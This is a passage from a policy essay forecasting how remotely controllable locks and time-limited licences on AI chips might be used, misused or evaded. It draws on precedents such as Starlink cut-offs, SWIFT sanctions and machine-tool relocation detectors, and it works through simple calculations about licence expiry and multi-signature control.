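Other controls have stayed within their original purpose or shrunk. DJI turned its no-fly zones into warnings. In nearly 20 years, no government is known to have used a relocation detector to shut down a lawful factory, and there is no known report of Deere locking its Russian customers' tractors. Taken together, the precedents suggest that controls in AI chips are likely, at perhaps 80%, to be put to a second use of some kind. Foreign buyers most fear that a government will lock chips that a customer bought lawfully and used within the agreed terms, to win a political dispute. That is much less likely, at perhaps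 one in three.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes guarding against this by having chips reject any update to the control unless several countries have approved it. No single government could then quietly change the rules, but an urgent security fix might also have to wait for all the approvals.

### Threats will outnumber shutdowns

Counting reported cases is a nearly worthless way to compare the frequency of threats and actual disruptions, because thousands of people notice an outage, while a threat made in a private meeting may leave no trace. The count would suggest that disruptions are more common. Most of the cases in the table involve something that stopped or lost support, and there are only two well-reported threats of a cut-off, SpaceX's over payment in 2022 and the American negotiators' in 2025.

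The better argument is about incentives. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage". A supplier that carries out a threat loses some of that advantage and gives every other customer a reason to leave.

This reasoning doesn't apply to smugglers. A warning would only give a smuggler time to take the chips offline, so a government that found a smuggled cluster would probably lock it first and announce it later. Threats are useful against a customer who can offer something in return, such as a change of policy. There is about a 60% chance that threats will outnumber shutdowns in disputes of that kind, though outsiders may never be able to check.

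### The maker's home government will have the decisive say

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how governments come to control systems that companies built for their own reasons. Firms looking for efficiency tend to create networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. New users join the hub that already has the most users, so it grows and becomes harder to leave. Their main example is SWIFT, the service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted a faster and safer replacement for telex and did not intend it to be used for sanctions.

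A government can exploit a hub by watching what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or by cutting others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either way, it needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies together met both conditions for financial messages. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for making them cut off other states.

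Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* applies the theory to AI chips. He estimates Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at between 70% and 95%, so a feature that Nvidia adds will reach most buyers worldwide. He thinks Washington could plausibly direct American firms to disable chips remotely in wartime. In the theory's terms, location verification gives the United States a panopticon, and a lock would give it a chokepoint. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia and an agency that enforces export rules. It can already stop future sales, but it has no way to disable chips that customers already have.

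Farrell and Newman's theory excludes ordinary trade in goods that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. AI chips have few suppliers, so their sale is already a chokepoint, but once sold they can run for years without contacting a supplier. If a chip needed a new licence every month, its user would depend on the issuer for as long as the chip ran. Licensing would therefore create a second chokepoint, in the use of chips.

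Several cases support the forecast. Ericsson could support Russian networks only for as long as Swedish permits allowed. The prosecutor lost his email because of American sanctions, whichever organisation closed the account. The clearest contrary case is Starlink in 2022, when Musk appears to have decided where it worked without an order from any government. By October 2026, though, he was saying that limits on Starshield were up to the military or the president. Nayara is a more lasting exception, because a company with offices in many countries has to answer to more than one government. Microsoft acted in response to European rather than American sanctions, and it restored the service after an Indian court took up the case.

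If a lock exists and Washington wants to use it, there is about an 80% chance that Washington rather than Nvidia will have the final say. Washington's aims are harder to predict, and a lock built for one administration's purposes would pass to the next. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, which it may not do for much longer.

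American officials worry that China could remotely disable cranes in US ports and cars on US roads. Castro argues that even close allies would react similarly to American chips. Some supporters of chip controls share part of this concern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that a regulator could disable if their owner broke the rules, but warns that such enforcement may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. It advises limiting this enforcement to a narrow set of cases, such as those where speed is particularly valuable.

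### Mistakes will stop lawful chips

Nearly every control used on a large number of devices has affected people it was not aimed at. Ukrainian soldiers lost Starlink because they had not registered in time, and a car-loan servicer allegedly disabled the cars of people who were not in default. A lock on AI chips is about 95% likely to disable some lawful owners' chips by mistake.

Even a very reliable lock would wrongly stop some chips at a large site. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly stopped in a given month, and these faults were independent, the chance of a month with no faults at a site with 100,000 chips would be 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

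A lock tied to location would cause further errors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that run only if they can show that they are near a trusted landmark server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that regulators could "assume the worst" when the message delay between chip and server is too long to rule out a forbidden location. If a lock followed this rule, network congestion could stop an honest owner's chips. The same paper warns that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic until the servers stopped responding, which could have the same effect.

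The harm also depends on whether the lock is reversible. A blocked Starlink terminal worked again once it was added to the list. Some proposed defences against tampering would destroy the chip by blowing fuses inside it or igniting a thin layer of reactive particles on its surface. If the alarm were false, the owner would lose a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

Data centres could probably get a mistaken lock lifted sooner than soldiers, car owners or civilians waiting to register a satellite dish, because they employ specialists and their supplier wants their next order.

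### Targets will adapt before they switch supplier

Nearly all known targets of these controls tried to work around them. Russian units found Ukrainians to register terminals for them, Russian airlines bought parts through intermediaries, and the prosecutor opened an account in Switzerland. There is about a 95% chance that owners of locked chips will find at least a partial workaround.

Evaders could rent chips in another country, keep using older chips without locks, or have a laboratory try to defeat the locks. Delays in introducing locks would help them, because makers would keep selling chips without locks in the meantime.

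Switching suppliers takes time. Ukraine kept using Starlink after the Kherson outage because it had nothing comparable, and Denmark ordered more F-35s during a dispute with Washington. Castro argued in 2024 that chip controls would add no value for customers and would send revenue to foreign competitors. He may be right in the long run, but Chinese companies that knew of the backdoor allegations still paid three times the previous year's price for Nvidia servers. Outside China, there is probably less than a one-in-four chance that most buyers would leave American chips within three years of a lock. China was already trying to replace them, and Kellerman notes that if China succeeded, the United States would gradually lose the power a lock gave it.

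### Where chips differ from terminals and tractors

Starlink terminals are useless without SpaceX's satellites, but AI chips can run offline. A lock triggered by a remote command would therefore be much weaker on chips than Starlink's controls are on terminals. Some developers already want to keep their data centres offline to protect their models from theft.

AI chips are also concentrated in a few places. Ukraine had to register about 200,000 terminals spread among soldiers, companies and households, whereas one owner can have 100,000 chips in a single building. This concentration makes registration and inspection easier, and *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends preserving it by selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and promoting cloud access. But one wrong decision about a single customer could stop a large part of a country's AI computing. Smugglers also do not always operate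 at that scale. One researcher told Transformer that their shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

Chips usually lose value quickly, whereas a good lathe lasts for decades. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that AI chips last around three years, or that their owners upgrade every two. If a hostile laboratory took 18 months to break a lock, the lock would have protected the chip for half of a three-year life, and the maker could fix the flaw in the next generation. Because chips lose value quickly, refusing to sell new ones is also a powerful penalty, and may make a lock less necessary. But relying on this is risky, because prices in China show that chips keep their value where buyers can't get newer ones.

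The largest difference is that AI chips can be rented, and a cloud operator can close a customer's account in minutes even if the chips have no built-in controls, much as Microsoft suspended Nayara's. The first important political cut-off of AI computing may well happen this way. Critics who fear American control over foreign users of AI therefore have reason to worry about cloud contracts now. A chip lock would mainly extend that control to customers who had bought their own hardware to avoid it.

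### Thirty days without renewals

In a hypothetical foreign data centre with 100,000 chips, each chip has a licence that lasts 30 days. The renewal dates are evenly spread, so about 3,300 chips need a new key every day. If the issuer stopped renewing the licences, all of them would expire within 30 days.

The chips shut down gradually after the renewals stop. After *t* days, 100,000 × (1 − *t*/30) chips are still running, which is about 83,000 after five days, 67,000 after ten, 33,000 after twenty and none after thirty. Over those 30 days the owner gets 1.5 million chip-days of computing, equal to running all 100,000 chips for 15 days.

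Large jobs would be disrupted sooner than these averages suggest. A training run that needs 80,000 chips at once would have to stop or shrink after six days. Smaller tasks could continue almost until the last licence expires, because the operator knows each expiry date and could move a hospital's or a bank's work to the chips with the longest time left.

If a chip's licence ran out after a set amount of computing, the owner could ration what was left. For example, if each full licence covered 30 days of work at full speed, an owner of 50,000 chips could run 10,000 at a time and carry on for 150 days. A licence that ran out after a set time would prevent this, provided that the owner could not tamper with the clock.

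The slow decline gives both sides time to bargain. The United States suspended military aid to Ukraine in March 2025 and reversed the decision after eight days. A suspension of that length would stop about 27% of the data centre's chips, and the issuer could restore them with new keys. An instant lock would have stopped every service in the building before the negotiators met. The slow decline would also give the owner time to go to court. Microsoft restored Nayara's accounts two days after an Indian court issued notice, and only about 6,700 chips would have stopped in two days.

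But the time before a licence expires also helps someone planning an attack, who could finish a training run in the first week and copy the model to other computers, where no chip licence would affect it. Seven-day licences would leave less time, but the issuer would have to deliver about 14,300 keys a day instead of 3,300, with more chances for mistakes.

Licences also make it easy to disguise a decision. Somebody has to deliberately send a lock command, but a government that wanted to put pressure on the data centre's owner could let licence renewals fall behind and blame a backlog. For the first few days, no outsider could prove otherwise.

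### What a reliable lock could make possible

The argument for locks is that they could allow sales that Washington would otherwise block for fear that the buyer will pass the chips on to China. A lock that reliably stopped diverted chips from working would weaken the reason to block them, and most buyers would prefer a chip that might be shut down to no chip.

In December 2024, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise to exempt hardware with those features from new export restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly proposes tightening controls only for less secure chips, and lists licences among the ways to enforce limits on where chips go and who uses them. Japan's trade ministry has set a precedent by giving lighter treatment to machine tools with relocation detectors. This shows that a government will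 reduce paperwork in exchange for a built-in control, though Japan's ministry deals mostly with individual factories and not with a rival's most important technology.

Some supporters of tighter enforcement do not want a lock on the chips. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues for compulsory location verification because companies would only have to detect and report diversion, without giving up control of their proprietary information. If reporting catches enough smuggling, adding a lock may allow few additional exports.

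Locks might also support agreements between rivals. Two governments that promised to limit dangerous AI training would each suspect the other of cheating, and chips that could not run without approval would give each some assurance that the other was complying. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions chips that need the consent of several parties to run.

The number of signatures required determines who can stop a chip. Suppose five countries can each sign a chip's licence. If the chip needs all five signatures to run, any one country can stop it by refusing. If it needs only three, at least three countries must refuse. In general, blocking a chip that needs *k* of *n* signatures takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. A three-of-five rule would protect a buyer from a sudden change of mind in Washington, but it would also keep Washington from stopping a smuggled chip unless two other countries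 agreed.

None of the cases in the table involved rivals sharing control of a lock, so the precedents neither support nor refute this hope. The closest case is Ukraine's allowlist, which needed a government to compile it and a company to enforce it, but the two were cooperating against a common target.

### How much a dozen cases can prove

Twelve cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Seven arose from Russia's invasion of Ukraine or the sanctions that followed. Three involve SpaceX and two involve Microsoft. If Musk had been more cautious or Ukraine had used a different satellite network, a quarter of the cases might look different.

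Publicity also distorts the sample, because a combine disabled in Chechnya is more likely to be reported than a routine unlock code for a lathe in Ohio. Some controls may have worked in secret, especially on weapons, where neither the supplier nor the embarrassed customer would want to admit it. Other supposed uses may have been ordinary faults blamed on a foreign government.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody has counted the times when a supplier could have stopped a machine and chose not to. That count would include Deere's Russian customers and the buyers of millions of other connected machines. Ten shutdowns would suggest that suppliers readily use their power if there had been 20 serious disputes, but that they almost never use it if there had been 2,000.

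A long record without political shutdowns is weaker evidence that they won't happen than it seems. Suppose relocation detectors had gone exactly 20 years without a shutdown for political reasons. If the chance of one were 14% every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a record (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The calculation also assumes that any shutdown would have become public. Most of those years were peaceful for the countries that bought the machines, so they are a poor guide to a crisis over Taiwan.

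These gaps most affect the estimates of how often governments will threaten to use a chip lock or carry out a political shutdown. Those estimates depend directly on the missing count, so they could be badly wrong. What happens after someone uses a control is easier to judge, because each known shutdown provides evidence about it. Secret cases could change that judgement only if their targets behaved very differently from the court officials, airlines and Russian soldiers who started looking for workarounds as soon as they were cut off.
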